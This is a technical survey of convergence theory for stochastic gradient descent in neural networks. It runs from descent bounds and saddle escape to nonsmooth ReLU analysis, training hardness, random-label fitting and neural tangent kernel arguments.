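A deep network's loss isn't convex, so a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum. Most convergence proofs for networks show only that the gradient becomes small. The simplest takes a few lines of algebra and gives an explicit number of steps.

### The descent bound

Suppose the loss J is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then a move from θ to θ′ changes the loss by at most what the slope predicts plus a quadratic term:

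J(θ′) ≤ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

An SGD step moves the parameters by −αgₖ, where gₖ equals the full gradient on average and its noise has a variance of at most σ². Substituting this move and averaging over the random draw gives

E[J(θₖ₊₁) | past] ≤ J(θₖ) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇J(θₖ)‖² + ½α²Lσ²

If α is at most 1/L, the factor in brackets is at least ½, so

½α‖∇J(θₖ)‖² ≤ J(θₖ) − E[J(θₖ₊₁) | past] + ½α²Lσ²

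Now add up T steps and average over all possible runs. The losses cancel except for the first and the last, and their difference can't exceed Δ, the amount by which the initial loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Dividing by ½αT gives

average of E‖∇J(θₖ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(αT) + αLσ²

Longer training shrinks the first term. The second is a noise floor, which only a smaller step size or less noise can lower. The constant step size that minimizes the bound is α = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), which makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of 2√(2ΔLσ²/T).

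A language model that starts by spreading its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.4, so Δ = 10 is realistic. Take L = 100 and σ² = 1 for illustration. To guarantee an average squared gradient of 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.01, we need 8 × 10¹¹ steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷. For 600,000 steps, the bound is 0.115 even with the best step size for that number of steps. Without noise, 2 × 10⁷ steps of size 1/L would be enough to guarantee 10⁻⁴.

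Minibatches reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples. Averaging over 20,000 examples divides σ² by 20,000, and the bound then reaches 10⁻⁴ in 4 × 10⁷ steps, which still use 8 × 10¹¹ examples. Increasing the batch size further reduces the number of steps less than proportionally, because the best step size has reached its limit of 1/L.

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved a bound of this kind on the average squared gradient over a run. The gradient must therefore be small at some of the parameter values, but we can't tell which ones because we see only noisy gradients. To get around this, they stopped at a random step. With a constant step size, every step is equally likely to be the last, so the expected squared gradient at the stopping point equals the average over the run.

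In a single run, the squared gradient at the stopping point can still exceed twice the bound, with probability at most one half. Ghadimi and Lan therefore proposed doing several independent runs, estimating the gradient at each stopping point, and keeping the point with the smallest estimate. With ten runs, the chance that all of them exceed twice the bound is below one in a thousand.

The bound covers weights from a randomly chosen iteration, but people who train networks keep the last weights. Shrinking step sizes give a similar guarantee. Weissmann shows that with step sizes of 1/(L√(k + 1)), the smallest expected squared gradient in the first K iterations shrinks at least as fast as ln K/√K, even though the squares of these step sizes have an infinite sum.

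### Why no method can do much better in general

Could a cleverer algorithm need far fewer gradients? Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that it can't without further assumptions. If ε is the target for the expected length of the gradient, every algorithm that relies on stochastic gradients needs at least

c × ΔLσ²/ε⁴

of them on some L-smooth loss, where c is a fixed constant. The bound for SGD has the same form with 8 in place of c, so SGD is optimal up to a constant factor. (Ghadimi and Lan write the rate as 1/ε² because their ε is a target for the squared length.)

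The proof builds a loss whose parameters form a chain. Each exact gradient reveals at most one new parameter in the chain, and the gradient stays large until the algorithm has moved about ΔL/ε² of them away from zero. With noise, the stochastic gradient's entry for the next parameter is nonzero only with probability about ε²/σ², and it is then scaled up so that its average equals the exact value. Finding each parameter therefore takes about σ²/ε² attempts. With the numbers above and ignoring constants, the chain has 10⁷ parameters, and each takes 10⁴ attempts to find.

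For convex losses, these two quantities add instead of multiplying. The best algorithms then need about √(ΔL)/ε + σ²/ε² stochastic gradients, or about 13,000 in the example instead of 10¹¹. Yoel Drori and Ohad Shamir showed that plain SGD, however, can need on the order of 1/ε⁴ even for a convex loss.

An extra assumption can also help in the non-convex case. Suppose that each example's gradient changes smoothly with the parameters, in a mean-square sense, and that the algorithm can compute it at two parameter values for the same example. The difference between the two gradients is then much less noisy than either one. Methods that use such differences need only about 1/ε³ stochastic gradients, and Arjevani and colleagues proved that this rate is the best possible.

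The lower bound is for the worst case, and the chain used to prove it is artificial. Nothing suggests that training a network requires finding its parameters one at a time. Still, any proof that networks train faster than this bound must use a property of networks more specific than smoothness.

### Following the gradient flow

The descent bound covers a fixed number of steps. To find out where SGD goes in the long run, Lennart Ljung, Harold Kushner, Michel Benaïm and others compared it with a differential equation. Rearranging the update gives

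(θₙ₊₁ − θₙ)/αₙ = −∇J(θₙ) + noise

If we treat the step size αₙ as an amount of time, the left side is a velocity. Without the noise, and with very small steps, the parameters would follow the gradient flow

dθ/dt = −∇J(θ)

As the steps shrink, the comparison becomes more accurate because each unit of time contains more steps, and their errors average out. With steps of 1/n, one unit of time takes SGD from step 1,000 to about step 2,718. The noise accumulated over those steps has a standard deviation of about 0.025σ, which is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes. Over one unit of time starting from step 1,000,000, the standard deviation is only about 0.0008σ.

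Benaïm and Morris Hirsch made this precise with the asymptotic pseudotrajectory. Suppose the gradient flow starts from the SGD path's position at time t. The path is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory if, for every fixed T, the largest gap between the path and the flow over the next T units of time goes to zero as t grows.

The gradient flow lowers the loss except at stationary points, so if the path of SGD stays in a bounded region, it can only settle among those points. Unlike the argument based on the distance to a minimum, this one allows any number of stationary points. It does require a quantity that decreases along the flow, which here is the loss. Without one, stochastic approximation can follow a cycle forever, as Robin Pemantle notes in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

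The bounded region is essential too, because small errors can add up over an infinite time. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, by Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, gives an example of a flow with two coordinates. The first grows at speed 1, and the second, the height, shrinks towards zero ever more slowly. A flow line that starts at (999, 1) has a height of 0.990 after 10 units of time. A path that starts there and moves at the same speed but stays at a height of 1 is then only 0.01 away. This 10-unit gap keeps shrinking for starting points further along the path, so the path is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory. Yet its height never falls, even though the height of every true flow line goes to zero.

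### Convergence with probability one

Ljung's convergence theorem of 1977 assumed that the parameters stay bounded, and much of the later literature did the same. Mertikopoulos and colleagues instead proved it, from assumptions about the loss and the noise:

- the loss is L-smooth and its gradient has a bounded length;
- the parameter values with a loss below any given level form a bounded set, and so do those with a sufficiently small gradient;
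- the noise averages to zero, and the average of its length to the power q is bounded, for some q of at least 2.

They also required the loss to be differentiable as many times as there are parameters. Even a network with a billion parameters can meet this condition if its activation functions are infinitely differentiable, as tanh is.

The proof of boundedness first shows that SGD must repeatedly come close to the stationary points, because otherwise the loss would fall without limit. From there, SGD can move only a limited distance in a fixed time. By the end of that time, the gradient flow either has lowered the loss by a definite amount or is still near the stationary points, and SGD follows the flow closely enough to end up back in the same bounded region. The argument then repeats.

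With probability one, the parameters approach a connected set of stationary points that all have the same loss. If the noise has a finite q-th moment, the theorem covers step sizes of 1/nᵖ for p above 2/(q + 2) and up to 1. With only finite variance (q = 2), p must exceed 1/2, as in the Robbins–Monro conditions. With q = 6, p must exceed 1/4. If the noise is bounded, any positive p up to 1 works.

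Assuming bounded gradients is a serious restriction, since it excludes even the squared error for a Gaussian mean, whose gradient θ − y grows without limit. Jin, Cheng and colleagues removed this assumption in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*. They require the step sizes to have an infinite sum and a finite sum of p-th powers for some p above 2, which allows step sizes of 1/√n. The noise may grow with the gradient, and the higher powers of the stochastic gradient need to be bounded only in certain regions. They proved that the loss converges to its value at some stationary point and that the gradient goes to zero, both almost surely and in mean square. But they still assumed an L-smooth loss that goes to infinity in every direction.

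Weissmann uses the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which requires neither bounded regions nor a loss that goes to infinity, but gives a weaker result. Under the Robbins–Monro conditions, the loss converges and the gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, but this result doesn't exclude large gradients in between.

### Escaping from saddles

A stationary point can be a saddle, and gradient descent without noise can converge to one from special starting points. Noise should prevent this by pushing the parameters off any path that leads into the saddle. Pemantle proved in 1990 that it does, under certain conditions on the noise. The survey gives the argument for a single parameter when the nth step has size about 1/n and the average move near an unstable point is away from it.

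On any run that converges to p, the probability of converging to p, given the run so far, must approach one. To prove that convergence to p has probability zero, it is therefore enough to show that this conditional probability always stays below some fixed number less than one.

After step n, the remaining noise has a total variance of about 1/n, because the sum of 1/k² from n onwards is about 1/n. So with at least some fixed probability that doesn't depend on n, the noise carries the process a distance of order 1/√n away from p. From there, the average step points further away from p. The noise that remains is also of order 1/√n, so with a probability that again doesn't depend on n, it never brings the process back.

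Pemantle's theorem for several parameters requires a saddle with no flat directions, which excludes connected sets of saddles. Networks have many such sets because different weights can give the same outputs. Rong Ge and colleagues later allowed flat directions, but with a constant step size and a small probability of failure. That probability reaches zero only if the step size shrinks to zero.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that SGD with steps of 1/nᵖ has probability zero of converging to a smooth connected set of strict saddles, wherever it starts. Along that set, the negative curvatures and any positive ones must be bounded away from zero. In addition to the assumptions above, the noise must be bounded and must push in every direction, meaning that the average of its positive part along any direction exceeds a fixed positive constant.

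Noise from minibatches doesn't always satisfy this. In the two-weight coin, where the log-odds are ab, the gradient for one toss is

(p − y)(b, a)

where p is the predicted probability of heads and y is the outcome. At the saddle a = b = 0, this is zero for heads and for tails, so there is no noise at all. If SGD starts on the line a = −b, every toss keeps it on that line. With small steps that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, it then converges to the saddle with probability one.

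A random starting point almost never lies exactly on the line, and SGD escapes the saddle from any other starting point. Each step multiplies a + b by 1 − α(p − y). Near the saddle, p − y averages about −0.2, so a + b grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.2α per step on average. SGD therefore does not always need noise in every direction to escape, though such noise is sufficient.

For the training loss, the condition that the noise has a component in every direction fails whenever a network has more parameters than examples. The noise is always a combination of the examples' gradients, so some directions have no noise. Ge and colleagues solved this by adding artificial noise to the gradient, which most training runs don't do.

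A deeper model can also have saddles that aren't strict, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. If we write the coin's log-odds as a product of three weights, abc, every second derivative of the loss is zero at a = b = c = 0. The loss near that point is approximately 0.693 − 0.2abc, so it still falls in some directions, but gradient descent leaves the saddle slowly. With α = 0.1 and all weights starting at 0.001, it takes about 50,000 steps to bring the weights to 0.5, compared with about 300 in the two-weight model.

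### Which assumptions networks break

Most of these theorems assume an L-smooth loss, and those on bounded parameters also assume that low losses occur only in a bounded region. Even the two-weight coin violates both assumptions. The curvature of its loss has no upper bound, and its minima form a curve that extends to infinity as one weight grows and the other shrinks.

The same happens in networks with linear or ReLU layers, where ReLU is the function max(0, x). If there are no bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. The network therefore has equally good weights arbitrarily far from zero.

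Without a global Lipschitz constant L for the gradient, descent can fail to converge even with decreasing steps, as in Dvoretzky's example. The same happens with two weights, a and b, and the squared error ½(1 − ab)². Starting from a = b = 10 with step sizes 0.1/n, both weights move to −89, then to about 35,000, and keep growing in magnitude.

Training starts with small weights and may never get near such values. If the weights stay in a bounded region, L needs to hold only there, and for smooth activation functions some L does. But the usual proofs that the weights stay bounded already assume a global L. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) identify this circularity as a significant gap in the theory of SGD for deep learning in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*.

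Even when L is known, the descent bound requires a step size α of at most 1/L. But full-gradient training often raises the highest curvature to about 2/α, which is called the edge of stability.

### Deep linear networks with a strong penalty

Nguegnang and colleagues broke the circle for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by N weight matrices with no activation function in between. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but its loss in terms of the weights is non-convex, as in the two-weight coin. They added a penalty to the squared error:

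λ(½‖W‖²)^β

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights. With β = 1, this is ordinary weight decay. Their theorem requires β to be at least the number of layers N, and if β = N, λ must also exceed a threshold that depends on the data.

Let r be the norm of the vector of all the weights. The network's output can grow like rᴺ, so the gradient of the squared error can grow like r^(2N − 1). The gradient of the penalty grows like r^(2β − 1) and points away from zero, so descent on the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. If β exceeds N, this pull is stronger than the error gradient on any minibatch once r is large enough. With sufficiently small steps, the weights then stay bounded whatever examples SGD draws.

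They proved that if the step sizes also satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, then with probability one the loss converges, the gradient goes to zero, and the distance from the weights to the set of stationary points goes to zero. As before, the proof uses an asymptotic pseudotrajectory, but it does not require a global L.

The step sizes for which convergence is guaranteed can be tiny. One experiment with three layers used β = 5 and λ = 0.00001, and with these values the formula for step sizes fixed in advance gives a first step of about 0.00003. An adaptive version, which allows larger steps while the weights are small, converged faster. The weights also stayed bounded in experiments with β = 2 and steps that did not meet the theorem's conditions, so the conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

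For three or more layers, the penalty grows much faster with the weights than ordinary weight decay does. With β = 5, doubling all the weights multiplies the penalty by 1,024, compared with 4 for weight decay. Nguegnang and colleagues describe the case without a penalty as very challenging and still open. So there is no general proof that plain SGD on the squared error keeps the weights bounded, even for networks that compute only linear functions.

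### When the weights settle at one point

A gradient that goes to zero doesn't guarantee that the weights stop moving, because they could drift forever along a valley of stationary points. The usual way to exclude this is an inequality named after Stanisław Łojasiewicz and Krzysztof Kurdyka. In its simplest form, it requires that near every stationary point θ*,

|J(θ) − J(θ*)|^κ ≤ C‖∇J(θ)‖

for some constant C and some κ below 1, both of which may depend on the point. The gradient therefore can't be too small while the loss is still far from its limit. For J = x² we can take κ = 1/2, and for x⁴ we can take κ = 3/4. Łojasiewicz proved that every analytic function has this property, meaning every function that equals its Taylor series near each point.

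The inequality limits how far the gradient flow can travel. Let u be the remaining excess loss J(θ) − J(θ*). Along the flow, u falls at a rate of ‖∇J‖², so u^(1 − κ) falls at a rate of

(1 − κ)u^(−κ)‖∇J‖² ≥ ((1 − κ)/C)‖∇J‖

The flow moves at speed ‖∇J‖, so the length of its path is the integral of ‖∇J‖ over time. This length is at most C/(1 − κ) times the starting value of u^(1 − κ). Because the length is finite, the path converges to a single point.

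Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, used this property to analyse Adam and ten other methods, including momentum and RMSprop. They proved that the weights converge to a single stationary point if the weights stay bounded. The result for Adam covers fully connected networks with squared error and analytic activation functions, such as softplus (ln(1 + eˣ)) or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). The more general theorem needs only a loss with the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property whose gradient is Lipschitz on bounded regions, so it doesn't need a global L.

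This is consistent with the case in which Adam ends up at the worst point of an interval, because that failure came from gradients that differed between examples, while Ibragimov and Jentzen assume that every update uses the exact gradient of the training loss. If the weights stay bounded, so do the gradients, and Adam's denominator stays between the small constant ε and some upper limit. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a separate, limited step size for each parameter.

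The step sizes must shrink like 1/n^ν, with ν above 3/4 and at most 1. Earlier proofs of this kind for Adam also required the momentum coefficient to approach 1 or tied it to the step size. Ibragimov and Jentzen allow the coefficient to stay fixed, as it usually does in practice.

The guaranteed convergence is slow. After n steps, the difference between the loss and its limit is at most a constant divided by 1 + 1/2^ν + … + 1/n^ν. For ν = 0.8, this sum grows like n^0.2, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many steps. For ν = 1, the sum grows only like ln n.

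The theorem still assumes that the weights stay bounded, which can fail in an ordinary classification problem. Suppose a network with a softmax output gives the correct class the highest logit on every training example. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a growing factor then lowers the cross-entropy towards zero without reaching it, just as in the coin model after ten heads in ten. A run that drives this loss to zero must have unbounded weights, so the theorem can't apply to it. Ordinary weight decay gives the loss a minimum at finite weights, but that doesn't prove that Adam's path stays bounded.

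### What backpropagation returns at a kink

Many networks use ReLU, whose slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The slope is undefined at zero, and software usually sets it to 0 there. The gradient of a ReLU network's loss can therefore jump, so the loss isn't L-smooth for any L.

The value at the kink can make backpropagation wrong even where the function as a whole is smooth. Consider

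f(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)

The function f(t) equals t everywhere, so its derivative is 1. But at t = 0, backpropagation uses a slope of 0 for both terms and returns a derivative of 0. Gradient descent on the loss ½(1 − f(t))² therefore never moves if it starts at t = 0, although the loss is ½ there and 0 at t = 1.

Convergence theory for such functions replaces the gradient with a set, the Clarke subdifferential. At a given point, this set consists of the limits of gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable, and all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, it is the interval from 0 to 1. A point is Clarke critical if its Clarke subdifferential contains zero.

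In *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018) studied a version of SGD that replaces the gradient with any element of the Clarke subdifferential, plus noise that averages to zero. They assumed that the parameters stay bounded, the step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions and the growth of the noise is limited. Under these assumptions, every point that the parameters keep returning to is Clarke critical with probability one.

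Their theorem applies to "tame" functions, whose graphs are made of smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way. Functions built from polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and ReLU qualify, which covers all popular network architectures. A useful result needs some condition of this kind, because some continuous functions of one variable have the same interval as their Clarke subdifferential at every point, and if that interval contains zero, every point is critical.

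The proof follows the differential-equation method, with a flow whose velocity can be minus any element of the subdifferential. The crucial step is a chain rule. Along any reasonably regular path θ(t), and at almost every time,

dJ/dt = v · dθ/dt

for every v in the subdifferential. The choice of v at a kink therefore makes no difference to how fast the loss changes, and the loss falls along the flow unless the point is critical.

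Clarke criticality is a weak condition. For example, (1 − ReLU(x))², one of the simple functions that earlier theorems didn't cover, has slope 0 just to the left of zero and −2 just to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval [−2, 0]. Zero is therefore critical, even though the loss falls as x increases from zero. Every negative x is also critical, because the function is flat there. In a network, this corresponds to a ReLU unit that outputs zero on all the training data and gets no gradient.

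A gap remains between this theorem and actual training. In the example f(t) = t, the Clarke subdifferential at zero contains only 1, but backpropagation returns 0. Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels closed this gap by working with any set of vectors that satisfies the chain rule, which they called a conservative field. Such a field can contain both 0 and 1 at t = 0. A path that crosses zero at a positive speed spends no time there, and a path that stays at zero has zero velocity, so the chain rule holds at almost every time with either value.

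Bolte and Pauwels showed that backpropagation on a tame network always returns an element of a conservative field and that this element equals the true gradient except on a set of parameter values with zero volume. The earlier convergence argument still applies, but the limit could be an artificial critical point created by backpropagation, such as t = 0. They later proved that SGD avoids these artificial points for almost all starting points and step sizes.

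## Whether training reaches the highest likelihood

For non-convex losses, the convergence theorems guarantee at best convergence to a stationary point, and even a local minimum can have a much lower likelihood than some other set of weights. In 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues called the risk of ending in a local minimum the most obvious drawback of their procedure. But in their experience, networks very rarely got stuck in minima much worse than the best one, and only when they had just enough connections for the task. They argued that a few extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights that provide paths around the barriers surrounding poor minima.

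Gradient descent can miss the lowest loss even when the network is a single unit, ReLU(wx). Suppose the target is 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The loss is lowest at w = −2, where it is 0.5. It also has a local minimum at w = 1, where it is 2, and between them, at w = 0, it is 2.5. Gradient descent that starts with a small positive weight therefore ends at w = 1.

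If a model adds the outputs of two such units, with the first stuck at w₁ = 1 and the second starting slightly below zero, the second weight decreases to −2 and the loss falls to zero without rising along the way. With ten units and small random starting weights, training fails only if all ten starting weights have the same sign, which has probability 1/512.

### Fitting three units can be hard

No algorithm is likely to fit small networks efficiently in every case. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, where each unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly. If an algorithm could solve one NP-complete problem in time that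 grows only polynomially with the problem's size, every NP-complete problem could be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists.

The proof encodes a puzzle known to be hard as a data set. The puzzle is to divide a set of items into two parts so that no group in a given list lies entirely in one part. For example, if the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can put item 2 in one part and items 1 and 3 in the other.

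Each item becomes a negative example with a single 1 among its inputs, here (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each group becomes a positive example with a 1 for every member, here (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the origin is also positive. A hidden unit defines a plane through this space, and the items that the first plane separates from the origin form the first part. In a correct solution, that plane can't separate every member of a group from the origin, because it would then also separate their sum, which is the group's positive example. Six more examples, with three extra inputs, rule out other ways for the output unit to combine the two planes.

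Blum and Rivest left open whether the result extends to sigmoid units. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) credits Jones with proving hardness for two sigmoid hidden units and a linear output, and Goel and colleagues with proving it for a single ReLU unit. Froese and Hertrich proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that two-layer ReLU networks are hard to train even with two-dimensional inputs.

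These results concern the worst data sets for a given kind of network, and collections of photographs or sentences are not constructed to encode hard puzzles. Changing the network can also remove the difficulty. Blum and Rivest showed that a single threshold unit that receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any data that a variant of their network can. Linear programming finds that unit's weights in polynomial time.

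With enough hidden units, a perfect fit always exists and is easy to compute. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. We choose a direction along which all the inputs have different positions. Suppose three inputs have positions z = 1, 2 and 4 along it, and targets 5, −1 and 3. With hidden units ReLU(z), ReLU(z − 1) and ReLU(z − 2), the first input activates one unit, the second activates two and the third activates all three. We can therefore solve for the output weights one at a time, which gives 5, −11 and 8. The direction takes d parameters, and the thresholds and output weights take n each.

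### Networks that fit random labels

That construction doesn't show that SGD finds a perfect fit. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing the labels of an image data set with random ones and training standard networks on it, without changing the step sizes or other settings. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

Their main data set was CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on random labels but only 9.78% accuracy on test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network reached 100% in training and 85.75% on test images. Even a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34% of the random labels. On ImageNet, which has more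 than a million images in 1,000 categories, Inception fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Training with random labels took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and started converging on them sooner than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

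Once a network reaches 100% training accuracy, scaling up its last layer steadily lowers the cross-entropy towards zero, which raises the likelihood towards its highest possible value. The ImageNet run did not reach 100% accuracy and still got tens of thousands of labels wrong. The results also depend on the settings, since one of the networks, AlexNet, failed to converge on random labels when weight decay was turned on.

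Later work found that such networks do more than memorise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on new images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, but could also harm it when the later layers had become too specialised.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that optimisation works even when there is nothing to learn, so a proof of convergence may reveal nothing about accuracy on new data. For the same reason, an explanation of why training fits the data should also work for arbitrary labels. Why networks that can memorise still predict well on real data is a separate question, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses.

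### The neural tangent kernel argument

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave such an explanation for very wide networks. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

f(x) = (1/√m) [a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘReLU(wₘ·x)]

The output weights aᵣ are set randomly to +1 or −1 and then held fixed. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights wᵣ, which start as random Gaussian vectors. The inputs have length 1. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation for Gaussian outputs.

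The proof follows the predictions instead of the weights. Let uᵢ be the prediction for example i and yᵢ its target. With very small steps, the chain rule gives

duᵢ/dt = Hᵢ₁(y₁ − u₁) + … + Hᵢₙ(yₙ − uₙ)

where Hᵢⱼ is the inner product of two gradients, those of uᵢ and uⱼ with respect to the weights. It measures how much a step that corrects example j also changes the prediction for example i. For this network, Hᵢⱼ equals xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs. The n × n table of these numbers is called a Gram matrix.

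Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of H never drops below λ/2, for some positive λ. Then

d‖y − u‖²/dt = −2(y − u)ᵀH(y − u) ≤ −λ‖y − u‖²

so the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−λt). Local minima can't stop it, because the gradient can't be zero while any error remains.

The remaining step is to show that the eigenvalue stays large enough. The hidden weights start out random, so with many units H is initially close to its expected value. For two inputs separated by an angle φ, the expected entry is cos φ × (π − φ)/(2π), and the diagonal entries are ½. The smallest eigenvalue is 1/3 when the two inputs are 60° apart, but 0.003 when they are 1° apart, so a network takes over a hundred times longer to learn different targets for the closer pair. Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue, which they take as λ, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. This fits the observation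 that noise images are easier to memorise than similar photographs.

During training, H changes only when hidden units switch on or off for some example. Each unit contributes 1/√m of its output, so its weights move at a speed of at most √n‖y − u‖/√m. The error shrinks exponentially and starts at a size of about √n, so the total distance that a unit's weights move is at most of order

n/(λ√m)

A unit can switch on an example only if its starting input was within this distance of zero, which is unlikely when the distance is small. Adding up the possible changes over the n² entries of H shows that H stays close enough to its starting value if the distance is below about λ/n². This requires √m to be at least of order n³/λ², and therefore

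m ≥ constant × n⁶/λ⁴

The argument uses the eigenvalue to bound the movement and the movement to bound the eigenvalue, but it is not circular. If either bound ever failed, there would be a first moment of failure. Both bounds would have held until then, and together they imply that neither can fail at that moment.

Gradient descent with steps of ordinary size behaves similarly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) states the theorem for a step size of order λ/n². Each step then removes at least a fixed fraction of the loss, so the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

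The required width is enormous, since n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas 512 hidden units were almost enough in the random-label experiment. Later proofs for smooth activation functions need a width of only about n^(5/3)/d, or roughly 22,000 units for images of 3,072 numbers if we ignore constants and logarithms. For deep networks trained with SGD, early proofs required widths of order n²⁴ and n¹⁷. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes a two-layer result for the logistic loss that needs a width that grows only as a power of ln n. That result assumes some structure in the labels, so it doesn't explain how networks fit random labels.

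### Weights that barely move

The bound n/(λ√m) also implies that each unit's weights move less as the network gets wider. The predictions still reach their targets because many small changes add up. This limits the argument, because the gradients of the predictions then hardly change and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed at random before training. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues described the infinitely wide limit, in which H becomes a fixed function of the inputs called the neural tangent kernel.

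Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this lazy training and showed that it comes from the scale of the output, not from anything specific to networks. For example, suppose a model with one weight, α(w² − 1), starts at w = 1, where its output is 0, and the target output is 3. With α = 1, the weight has to double to 2, and the slope of w² also doubles. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.015, so the slope hardly changes and a straight line approximates the model well.

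Practical networks don't seem to train lazily. When Chizat and colleagues made convolutional image networks lazier by scaling up their output, test performance fell until it was no better than some classical linear methods. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks. Lazy training reaches zero loss only if the model has enough parameters to fit every example. They proved that with fewer parameters, gradient flow converges to a local minimum. Better weights may exist further from the starting point.

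It is harder to prove that training reaches the lowest loss when the weights can move far from their initial values. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) allows this movement and requires only one very wide block near the output. It proves that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, and that every exact stationary point outside an exceptional set of weights is a global minimum. It does not prove that gradient descent avoids that set.

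### Global convergence with added noise

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, removed the requirement that the weights stay near their starting values. They studied gradient flow with a penalty on large weights and random noise:

dθ = −∇J(θ)dt − (1/β)Λθ dt + √(2/β) dW

Here J is half the average squared error, and W is Brownian motion, which adds noise of equal strength in every direction. A larger β means less noise and a weaker penalty. The initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and inverse covariance matrix Λ.

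If the network is wide enough, the expected loss falls exponentially to a small positive floor. For one hidden layer with the usual initialisation, it is at most of order

β exp(−cm/(βn ln n)) + n/β

where the constant c depends on how well separated the inputs are. The second term shows that β must be much larger than n for the floor to be low, and the first requires m to be larger than about βn. The width therefore has to grow roughly like n². For deeper networks the second term becomes n²/β, so the width has to grow like n³. With 1,000 examples and a target loss of 0.01, this means about 10⁸ units for one hidden layer and 10¹¹ units per layer for a deeper network, ignoring constants and logarithms.

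The proof depends on the same noise that causes the floor. If the process runs forever, the distribution of the weights approaches a stationary distribution proportional to e^(−βJ) times the starting distribution. This product is the likelihood for Gaussian outputs with variance n/β, multiplied by a Gaussian prior. The process therefore ends up sampling weights from the posterior instead of settling at the maximum of the likelihood.

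In such processes, the distribution of the weights never moves further from the stationary distribution, a counterpart of the second law of thermodynamics. The stationary distribution is not too far from the starting distribution, so anything extremely unlikely at the start remains unlikely throughout training. At the start, the probability that the Gram matrix has too small an eigenvalue is at most about e^(−cm/(n ln n)). During training, this bound rises to roughly the (1/β)th power of that number, which produces the exponential in the floor. More noise keeps the distribution closer to its start but raises the floor.

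Tsipory and colleagues argue that even a better proof could not allow β to be much smaller than n if the labels are arbitrary. An earlier theorem implies that, with the amount of noise such a small β adds, the training loss and the loss on new data are nearly equal. Random labels can't be predicted on new data, so the training loss on them would also have to be high.

For one hidden layer, they also proved that turning off the noise and the penalty at a suitable time lets gradient flow reach zero loss, with probability approaching one as the number of examples grows. This requires the input dimension to grow more slowly than √n.

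The proof doesn't show that the weights move far, so they trained a small network to check. With noise, the gradients of its predictions turned well away from their starting directions, and the loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theorem implies.

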